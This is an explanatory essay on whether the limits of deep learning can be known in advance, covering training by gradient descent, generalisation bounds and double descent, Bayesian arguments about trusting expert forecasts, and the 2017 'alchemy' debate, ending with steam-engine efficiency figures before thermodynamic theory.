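# Can the limits of deep learning be known in advance?

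## What would count as a limit of deep learning, and what is missing from the theory?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training them instead of writing out their rules. Engineers feed data to a neural network with many layers and adjust it repeatedly so that it makes fewer errors. Today's chatbots, image recognition and machine translation all use this method, and its results have improved for more than a decade. There is no accepted theory of why it works so well, and nobody has shown where the improvement will end. Some people conclude that progress will stall, and others that nothing stands in its way. Judging either conclusion requires some idea of what would be limited, so this section starts by describing the networks.

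### Networks, loss and generalisation

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In a network that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, the brightness of each pixel goes in as a number. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as replacing every negative one with zero. The results go on to the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability that the picture shows a dog. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online publication Transformer.

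Before training, the weights are random and the output is worthless. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what training requires: the network f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights; a set of examples with their right answers; a loss L(θ), the number that measures how wrong the network's answers are; and a rule for changing the weights. The standard rule, gradient descent, fits on one line:

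θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient, ∇L, lists a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each weight then moves against its slope, by η times that slope. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its output is w × x, and its loss is the squared error. It trains on one example, where x = 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has fallen to 5.76. More steps bring w close to 3. Real training updates all the weights at once, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

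Engineers want a network to generalise, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this. A lookup table that stored every training photograph with its label would make no errors on them but would be useless on a new one. The lecture slides *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* describe the function that the network should imitate as "only partially observable", because only a sample of its inputs and outputs is available. So engineers hold some examples back from training and measure the error on those. Large networks do well on this test even though they have enough weights to memorise their data, and generalisation theory tries to explain why.

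Language models get most of their training from unlabeled text, in a stage called pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks perplexity could help to coordinate a slowdown in AI, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

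After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the update makes the successful attempts more probable. The checker may be a program that runs the model's code, a stored answer to a maths problem, or a second model trained on human ratings. It has to recognise a good solution, but nobody needs to write one out beforehand. The model may therefore learn through practice a skill that it learns poorly from text, so a limit on pretraining need not be a limit on the finished model.

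### Four kinds of limit

A ceiling is a level of performance that a given method will not exceed, whatever the reason. The reasons differ a great deal.

There are problems no neural network can solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it will finish or run forever. A neural network on a computer is a program, so the theorem applies to it regardless of its size or training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds a related result. It numbers all possible models, then defines the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The argument is sound, but a model could have one guaranteed error somewhere in an infinite list of questions and still beat every human expert on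 every question anyone cares to ask. RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту*, a September 2026 news item whose title means "the limit of superintelligence", treats Turing's theorem as a refutation of the technological singularity, the idea of runaway machine self-improvement. The theorem does rule out a machine that can solve everything, but it doesn't set a limit just above human level, since people have no general method for Turing's problem either.

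A network can also represent some functions that it cannot learn by gradient descent. Suppose a wall has 50 switches and one lamp, and the lamp is on whenever an odd number of switches in a hidden group of 25 are up. A small network with the right weights can compute this. The training data are random switch settings, each paired with the state of the lamp. A guess at the group that has one switch wrong predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, and so does a guess that has nearly every switch wrong. Because a nearly correct guess predicts no better than a bad one, gradient descent has hardly any slope to follow. There are over 100 trillion possible groups of 25, and the part of the gradient that depends on which group is the real one is so small that random variation between batches of examples drowns it. Yet ordinary algebra recovers the group from about sixty observations, so the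 data contain the information that gradient descent fails to extract.

A limit may also apply to only one architecture or training method. A typical language model takes in only a fixed number of tokens at a time, called its context window. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a preprint on language models in science, lists this as a hard bound because the model can't access anything outside the window. That is true of a given model with a given window, but engineers can move the bound by training a model with a longer window or attaching a search tool that fetches the relevant passage. The preprint also counts the window among the constraints that together define a ceiling for language models in empirical science, but a bound that engineers can move in these ways doesn't support such a general claim.

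Training methods reach their limits in a similar way. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the American think tank Brookings, held that the industry had apparently recognised in 2024 that "training time scaling has hit a wall", meaning that more data, parameters and computing time in training were bringing diminishing returns. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and credits its better performance to newer techniques applied after pretraining. Because those techniques are also deep learning, a limit in pretraining, if there was one, was not a limit of deep learning as a whole.

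Finally, some things are possible but cost too much. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises a current example from AI100, a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. The panel's view is that scaling, which means building AI with ever more computation and data, is running short of new high-quality data, and that computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects progress to continue through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so this limit applies only to scaling. A limit set by cost can also shift as prices fall. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and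 just under $1,000 in ten. The rate may not hold for a decade, and tomorrow's most capable models may need far more computation than today's.

"Deep learning will hit a limit" can therefore refer to a 1936 theorem about computability, a claim about for which tasks the loss has a slope that gradient descent can follow, a complaint about this year's models, or a remark about budgets. The theorem is certain but rules out almost nothing that anyone wants to build. The complaint about current models might be worth billions to an investor and still be out of date after the next release.

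### A limit on reaching what?

A claimed limit also depends on what the method is supposed to achieve. Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying of large language models (LLMs), "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". His own alternative, which learns to predict abstract summaries of what it observes instead of words or pixels, is also a neural network. So he could be right about LLMs even if deep learning reaches human-level AI. The forum post *For the Record* makes the bolder prediction that deep learning will not suffice for artificial superintelligence, even with architectures nobody has invented yet. Checking that prediction requires a rule of thumb for what would still count as deep learning, which the post provides but most predictions of a limit do not.

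For some goals, the limit may lie outside the network. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, observes that AI has done best in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data are plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. Results in cancer research, by contrast, are slow and messy. The piece compares this with the Manhattan Project, where the historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that the physicists' laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for 4 per cent of the cost and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for 80 per cent. The analogy is loose, since a budget share doesn't measure what slowed the project. Still, if the goal is to cure patients, progress could be limited by the length of clinical trials, which no theorem about gradient descent would reveal.

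### Two gaps in knowledge, two inferences

The theory has two holes in it, and people often run them together.

Deep learning lacks a theory that explains why trained networks generalise as well as they do. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic that such a theory will come, concede that "we have no unified scientific framework that explains why or how" networks perform so well, and that engineers found their training methods largely by trial and error. Researchers can record every weight and gradient at every step of training, but they can't yet reduce the interaction of billions of these quantities to something simple. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a blog post by a sceptic who partly recanted, credits one line of work with predictions that practice has confirmed, including a way to carry training settings over from small networks to large ones. The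 sceptic still calls the strong version of a theory, one that would explain generalisation, "far from established".

The theory also lacks a limit result that would place a general ceiling on deep learning. A limit result is a theorem, a physical law or a measured regularity from which a ceiling follows. Such results exist for particular tasks, designs and resources, but none sets a level that deep learning as a whole cannot pass on the tasks people care about. Transformer finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working any time soon. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, thinks a wall is a clear possibility, but Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes him describing it as "some difficulty that we don't foresee right now".

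Finding a limit of deep learning and explaining why it works are separate problems. Turing's theorem applies to networks that nobody understands, so a limit can be proved without an explanation. And a theory could explain perfectly why today's networks recognise dogs in new photographs without implying anything about how good the networks of 2035 will be.

People have drawn an inference from each of these gaps in the theory. One is that we should expect progress to stall because nobody can explain why deep learning works. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a forum post from the time of the language model GPT-3, makes a milder argument. It says that forecasts of human-level AI from the people who build these systems deserve less trust, since the builders don't know why the systems work. Taken literally, that is a reason for wider error bars, and one commenter replied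 that it "cuts both ways", because anyone who forecasts that deep learning will fail is relying on the same poor understanding. The stronger form ignores this uncertainty and treats the lack of a theory as a sign that progress will stall.

The lack of a known limit is a weak reason to expect none, and careful writers seldom argue this so directly. *But won’t we run out of data*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of superintelligent AI, argues from the human example. Since the human body runs on about 100 watts and people learn from far less data than AI does, it sees no fundamental obstacle to a general intelligence that does the same. This is better than an argument from ignorance because human brains show that physics permits such a mind. But they don't show that gradient descent on a neural network can find one, and the page acknowledges that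 AI techniques may "hit some sort of wall".

Stated bluntly, both inferences start from a gap in our knowledge, but they reach opposite forecasts. Someone could accept both premises today without contradiction, so at least one of the inferences must be weaker than it sounds. We can find out how weak by treating each gap as evidence.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

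posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose you wonder whether your neighbour has gone on holiday. From what you know of her habits, you put the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Then you notice her car is gone. The probability of that is 0.9 if she is on holiday and 0.3 if she isn't, since she might be out on an errand. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds triple to 3 to 4. That is a probability of about 43 per cent, so she is still more likely not to be on holiday.

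Had the car been in the drive, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and the same starting odds would have dropped to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3 per cent. An observation can count in favour of a hypothesis only if its opposite would have counted against it. If it is raining, which is equally probable whether she is away or not, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

The lack of a theory of deep learning is evidence that progress will stall only to the extent that theories are more often missing when a technology is about to stall than when it is about to keep improving. Similarly, the failure to find a limit is evidence that none exists only to the extent that somebody would probably have found one by now if it did.

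## What does theory say about why neural networks generalise?

Mathematicians have been proving guarantees about learning from examples for decades, but the classical guarantees are too weak to rule out any result at all when applied to a large neural network. Later work has partly fixed this, and researchers disagree about how much is left to explain.

### The classical guarantee

The standard result has this form. With high probability,

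test error ≤ training error + a term of order √(d/n)

Test error is the error rate on new cases from the same source as the training data, and n is the number of training examples. The model's capacity, d, is roughly the number of examples it could fit whatever their labels were.

The square root comes from sampling. If someone picks a classifier before seeing the data, its error rate on n random examples is like the result of an opinion poll, and it misses the true rate by an amount of order 1/√n. Training is different, because it searches a huge set of classifiers for one that does well on the sample, and in a large enough set some will do well by luck. With N classifiers in the set, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most N × e^(−2nε²). Setting that chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

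ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a network has d weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, the number of possible versions N grows exponentially with d. So ln N is proportional to d, and the term is on the order of √(d/n).

For a network with d = 1,000,000 and n = 50,000, the term is √20, or about 4.5, so the bound guarantees only that the test error will exceed the training error by no more than 450 percentage points. Because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 100 million examples, yet networks of this size do well after training on 50,000 images.

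### Networks that memorise random labels

A million weights may overstate the network's real capacity. If gradient descent could reach only a few of the functions that the weights can represent, the right value of d would be much smaller and the bound might be useful. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". Nothing in the images predicts such labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. They then trained standard image networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

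| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels. When trained on random labels, they fitted the training images almost as well, but their accuracy on test images was about the same as guessing. A larger Inception network memorised random labels for 95.20 per cent of about a million images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

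The result rules out any explanation that rests on capacity alone. A capacity bound depends only on the network and the number of examples, and Zhang and colleagues kept both the same when they changed the labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy. A valid bound for that network must therefore allow a gap of 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels. Uniform stability, an older measure of how much swapping one training example changes the trained model, can't explain the difference either, because it doesn't depend on what the labels are.

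Engineers can discourage memorisation with methods known as regularisation, such as penalising large weights or adding cropped copies of the training images. Using both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels to 89.05 per cent, but the network reached most of that accuracy without them.

Test data can show that the network generalises without a capacity bound. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and for a single finished network the sampling formula has N = 1. If nobody used the test images to choose the network, its true error is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 1.2 points above the measured 14.25 per cent. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) derives tight guarantees from held-out data in this way. These guarantees are sound, but they don't explain why the network generalises, because they would hold equally for any network chosen without the test images.

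### Why narrowing the set of networks did not help

After the random-label experiment, theorists tried to shrink the set of networks that a guarantee has to cover. The classical bound relies on uniform convergence, which means training error and true error are close for every classifier in the set at once. A set containing only the networks that gradient descent reaches on natural data might give a useful bound. Many of the new bounds therefore replaced the number of weights with measures of the weights' size, such as how far they had moved from their random starting values.

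Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds could get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and updated the weights after every example. With n training examples, the test error fell in proportion to 1/n^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60 per cent. The problem was less severe when the networks trained on larger batches, but a good explanation shouldn't depend on batch size.

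They then proved that in some cases no amount of narrowing helps. Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few coordinates that reveal the label (the signal) and a great many that are random noise. Gradient descent learns the signal, but it also adds the noise from every training input to the weights. With their settings, the signal contributes 4 to the classifier's score in the right direction. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, because it hardly overlaps with the noise in the weights. On a training input, it contributes about 32, because the weights contain that input's own noise. The classifier is therefore right nearly every time on both new and training inputs.

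Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all the reversed inputs wrong. But reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original noise, so the reversed inputs are an ordinary training set. Uniform convergence has to hold on ordinary training sets, including this one, where the classifier's measured error is 100 per cent and its true error is close to zero. The best possible bound of this kind is therefore almost 100 percentage points, even for a set containing only classifiers that generalise well.

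Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network trained to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point onto the other sphere and relabelled it correctly, the network got every one wrong. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities rarely affect new cases, but they make the bound useless.

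The proof covers only bounds that work in both directions, as nearly all existing ones do. It does not settle whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, a reservation that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats.

### Double descent

As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. This is called double descent. Older textbooks taught only a U-shaped curve, in which error falls while the model captures more of the pattern, then rises as it starts to fit the noise. That curve would imply a ceiling, because beyond a certain size larger networks would only get worse. Double descent became well known after 2019, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to at least 1989 and shows that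 it also occurs in linear models.

Suppose the right answer is always the average of two measurements. In the first training example, both measurements are 1 and the answer is 1. In the second, the measurements are 1 and 1.01, but someone has mistakenly written the answer as 1.1 instead of 1.005. A model with one weight for each measurement can fit both recorded answers only if its weights are −9 and 10. Given new measurements of 1 and 1.2, it predicts 3, when the right answer is 1.1.

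If we add a third measurement that is unrelated to the answer and happens to be 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. For the new case, the model predicts 1.1 if the irrelevant measurement is 0 and about 1.2 if it is 1. The third weight fits the recording error, which leaves the other two close to their true values.

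A model with as many weights as examples can fit the data in only one way, even if that solution is contorted. With more weights, it can fit them in more than one way, and training tends to find a simple solution. Wilson thinks the same is true of large neural networks, and that simple solutions make up a larger share of all the solutions that fit as the networks grow.

### Guarantees from compression

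A preference for simple solutions can also produce a better guarantee. The classical argument treats all N classifiers alike. Suppose instead that, before seeing the data, we give each classifier h a prior probability P(h), and give simpler classifiers more. The bound for the classifier that training finds is then

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If the prior gives shorter descriptions higher probability, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits in the network's compressed file. The number of weights does not matter as long as the file is small.

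This kind of bound takes different values for true and random labels. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the labels themselves contain that much information. The square-root term is then greater than 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that has learned what dogs look like may compress much further. If it fits into 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, the term is about 0.24. Wilson cites a 2022 result from this family of methods showing that, with at least 95 per cent probability, a network with millions of weights has an error of no more than 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

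Language models were harder because each token depends on the tokens before it, which breaks the sampling argument. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) therefore counted each whole document as one example. The loss can also be arbitrarily large when a model gives the correct token a probability near zero, so they capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. To get a small file, they started the weights at random values and let training adjust only a short list of numbers, from which a fixed formula computes the changes to all the weights.

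This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million weights, and larger models got better bounds. That is good evidence that the models learn regularities and don't just reproduce their training text. But "non-vacuous" here means only that the guarantee is better than uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a guaranteed error rate of at most 99.9 per cent would qualify.

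*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens rather than documents as examples. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, n becomes 1,000 times larger and, with everything else equal, the square-root term shrinks by a factor of about 32. The model file could then be larger, which matters because the document-level bounds needed extreme compression.

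However, the guarantee covers only the compressed network, which may not be the one people use. Nagarajan and Kolter had already made this point with their linear classifier. Deleting the noise from its weights leaves a very simple classifier with an excellent bound, but that bound doesn't fully explain why the original works with the noise included.

### Is generalisation still a mystery?

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", because the prior-based bounds are decades old and the supposedly strange behaviour appears in much simpler models. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty on the coefficients that gets heavier with each power. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but it fits a simple curve when the data lie near one. He also shows that a Gaussian process, a statistical method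 with no layers to train, reproduces the random-label results. He recommends using very flexible models with a mild preference for simplicity, and he counts large neural networks among them.

Others think the existing explanations are incomplete. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reviews the work that followed the random-label experiment and finds no satisfactory explanation of generalisation. Simon and colleagues accept that a bias towards simple functions captures something important, but want to know how the architecture, data and training process produce it.

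This is partly a disagreement about what an explanation has to cover. Wilson has explained how a model that can memorise noise can generalise at all, and a polynomial is enough to demonstrate this. It is harder to explain why training this kind of network on photographs or text produces a solution that compresses well. A compression bound can't explain that, because it can be computed only after someone has trained the network and measured the size of the compressed file.

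Wilson also partly answers the harder puzzle. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that most solutions that fit the data generalise well, and that finding them doesn't depend on any special property of gradient descent. But he calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He is also more cautious than his title, saying that deep networks are in many ways not well understood and that it isn't entirely clear why they learn useful internal descriptions of their inputs so efficiently.

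### The case that a theory is coming

Simon and colleagues expect the missing explanation to come from studying the training process, much as mechanics studies motion. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is taking shape:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. When they remove the nonlinear step from every layer, for example, the equations show that the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later.
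- Networks become easier to analyse as their layers become infinitely wide. Depending on how the size of the starting weights shrinks with width, the network's internal features either stay almost fixed during training or adapt to the data.
- Some measurements obey simple laws. Scaling laws, which relate loss to size, data and computing power, are the best known. Another concerns the curvature of the loss, which in full-batch training rises to about 2/η and then stays there.
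- Theory can separate some of the settings of training from one another, so that engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a wide one.
- Different systems often turn out alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The curvature law is a typical example of how far the theory has got. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. Once a is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. The one-weight network in the previous section has a curvature of 8, so it would fail to train with η above 0.25. Theorists can explain in some detail why real networks stay near this boundary instead of diverging, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises towards it in the first place.

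The list is persuasive evidence that a science of deep learning is possible, but it explains little about why networks generalise. The closest thing to an explanation is a method that accurately predicts the test error of networks whose output depends linearly on their weights. But such networks don't learn new features, and the predictions tend to overestimate how much data real networks need. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that understanding "remains primitive".

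Simon and colleagues also answer people who doubt that a theory is possible. Some doubters say that competent researchers have looked for decades and found nothing. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is recent, that experiments on it are cheap and quick, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Other doubters say that large language models are too complicated to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, but say that partial theories already help engineers choose training settings. Others say that the real need is for a theory of data, since networks only pick up structure already in the data. Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary.

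Pointing out that other sciences also grew slowly would excuse almost any delay, so it is a weak argument on its own. More usefully, the paper lists ten open questions and predicts that a theory will settle them within the next decade. One is whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity, and if so, which. An answer would do much to settle the argument over Wilson's position.

### Why a vacuous bound is not a ceiling

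Each of these guarantees sets an upper limit on error. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights and was trained on 50,000 images. If d is the number of weights, the classical term is about 5.7, or 570 percentage points. The actual gap was 14 points, and a gap of zero would also have satisfied the bound. The bound is weak because of the method of proof, which has no bearing on how well the network can do.

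The same is true of Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. It limits a technique for proving things about neural networks rather than the networks themselves, and the classifiers in it generalise almost perfectly. A tight guarantee wouldn't limit how well networks can perform either. A network whose error is guaranteed to be at most 16.6 per cent may have an error of only 2 per cent, and the next network may do better.

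To establish a limit on performance, someone would have to prove that the error stays above some level however the training goes. Such lower bounds exist for certain problems, but they need separate arguments, because failing to guarantee that a network will generalise doesn't prove that it won't.

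## Should the lack of an explanation make us expect progress to stall?

The lack of a theory does not itself limit progress, but it could still be a bad sign. Engineers who don't know why their method works may predict its future poorly, and they may also run out of ways to improve it. These are separate worries, because the technology could keep improving even if the forecasts were worthless.

### Why distrust the experts?

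The forum post *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* argues for putting less trust in forecasts by the experts who build AI. These forecasts matter because a main reason to expect human-level AI this century is that most experts expect it. But the experts choose their architectures and loss functions largely by trial and error. They have rules of thumb, and nothing like the precise mathematics that physicists have for electrons. So when they predict human-level AI, they are probably extrapolating from rapid progress, as a layperson could.

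This is reasonable, though people who build models may know useful things that aren't theory, such as which recent experiments failed. A commenter called Linch gave better reasons to distrust experts' forecasts. AI experts have given inconsistent answers when a question was reworded, and Linch knew of no field where experts without an incentive to forecast well noticeably beat trained amateurs with good track records. Both points would hold even if deep learning had a complete theory.

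Distrusting a forecast doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Suppose your own estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 50 years was 30 per cent, and experts persuaded you to raise it to 60. If you stop trusting them, you go back to 30. But if your own estimate was 80 per cent and they persuaded you to lower it to 60, you go back to 80.

The post's author leaned towards a late date for human-level AI, and another commenter asked why 50 years or more should be the default. The author answered that human-level AI hasn't appeared yet and that current methods seem unlikely to produce it, but called this "a very weak justification". The author had no idea whether progress so far came to 5, 0.5 or 0.05 on a scale from zero (the 1950s) to 100 (human-level AI). Not knowing this is a good reason to be unsure about the date, but it doesn't favour a late one. The commenter was happy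 to argue against anyone more than 90 per cent confident of human-level AI within 50 years, but wanted a separate argument from anyone who put the chance below 10 per cent.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Linch also objected on more formal grounds. Before you see a piece of evidence, your belief should equal the average of the beliefs you might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This rule is known as conservation of expected evidence:

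P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H after you learn E. Let H be "this field's experts forecast well" and E be "this field has no theory". Suppose you are initially 40 per cent confident that the experts forecast well, and you think 80 per cent of fields have no theory. If learning that the field has no theory would lower your confidence in the experts to 35 per cent, learning that it has one must raise your confidence to 60 per cent, because 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 60 = 40.

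Linch doubts that experts deserve that extra trust because their field has a theory. Fifty years earlier, the leading approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. They could explain how their programs worked, but Linch thinks it would have been a mistake to trust their forecasts about AI.

The rule is sound, but the example is weak evidence. The rule requires experts with a theory to forecast better on average, so they could still do badly in one field. Suppose they forecast well 60 per cent of the time if theory helps and 40 per cent if it doesn't. One failure is then 1.5 times as likely if theory doesn't help, so someone who started at even odds would end up 60 per cent confident that it doesn't. Linch also cites no forecasts from the period. The symbolic researchers understood their own programs, but they had no theory of how much more a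 machine would need to match a person. A theory of why networks generalise might leave the same gap.

The rule weakens the argument more than the example does. Most people who follow AI already knew that deep learning lacked a theory. If you were already 95 per cent sure of that, confirmation can lower your confidence in the experts by at most about 3 points, from 40 per cent to 37, even if a theory would have made you trust them completely.

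### Does trial and error run out?

Doubtful forecasts are a reason to expect progress to stall only if we also assume that trial and error will stop producing improvements without a theory. That assumption is plausible, since engineers tend to find the easy improvements first, and a theory could help them find the harder ones.

Researchers argued over a related question in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won an award for an older paper. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts that Rahimi used the acceptance speech to call machine learning "alchemy", because it relied more and more on tricks that worked well but people understood poorly. He thought AI had become too important for that. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*.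 He and several colleagues later proposed remedies, such as removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works.

Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", and by rigour they mainly meant controlled experiments. Rahimi was not predicting a stall, but he and Recht did describe how trial and error could get stuck. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent or one of its variants can train it. The designs in use are therefore those that happen to suit these methods, and a faster training method can produce worse test results on them. If engineers have fitted every part to the others, changing any single part may make things worse even when a different combination would be better. Someone who tries one change at a time would then wrongly conclude that no further improvement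 was possible.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, found the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He said the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight. He thought theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful. If so, a missing theory is normal for a successful new technology. He wrote that blaming engineers for it was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who worked out its theory. The aeroplane is a slightly weak example, since Leonhard Euler published equations for the flow of fluids in 1757, long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

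Progress by trial and error in deep learning did not stall soon after Rahimi's complaint. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still described the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science", but they also credited the previous decade with rapid empirical progress. This is only a short test of the premise, because nine years is not long in the history of a technology.

### The steam engine before Carnot

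The steam engine provides a longer test. Engineers measured its efficiency by its duty, the pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. In Thomas Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston in. Much of the fuel went into reheating the cylinder after each stroke. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Engineers in Cornwall later used steam at higher pressure and shut off the supply partway through the stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing the piston as it expanded.

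*A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)*, by William Pole, gives the figures for Newcomen's type of engine, including an average that the engineer John Smeaton calculated in 1769. Pole also estimates what Smeaton's improvements achieved, and *The Cornish Pumping Engine* gives an average for Watt's engines. The last column below assumes that a bushel of coal weighs about 90 pounds and releases about a billion foot-pounds of heat.

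| Engines | Date | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen type, average of 15 at Newcastle | 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Newcomen type with Smeaton's improvements, average | 1770s | about 10 | 1% |
| Watt, average of 17 in Cornwall | 1793 | 19.6 | 2% |
| Cornish, best engines | about 1840 | about 90 | 9% |

Comparing an average with the best engines exaggerates the last step. Pole reports that Watt's engines reached a duty of 24 to 32 million when they let the steam expand, so the best Cornish engines had about three times that duty. Even so, engineers raised duty a great deal in 70 years without an accepted theory of heat engines.

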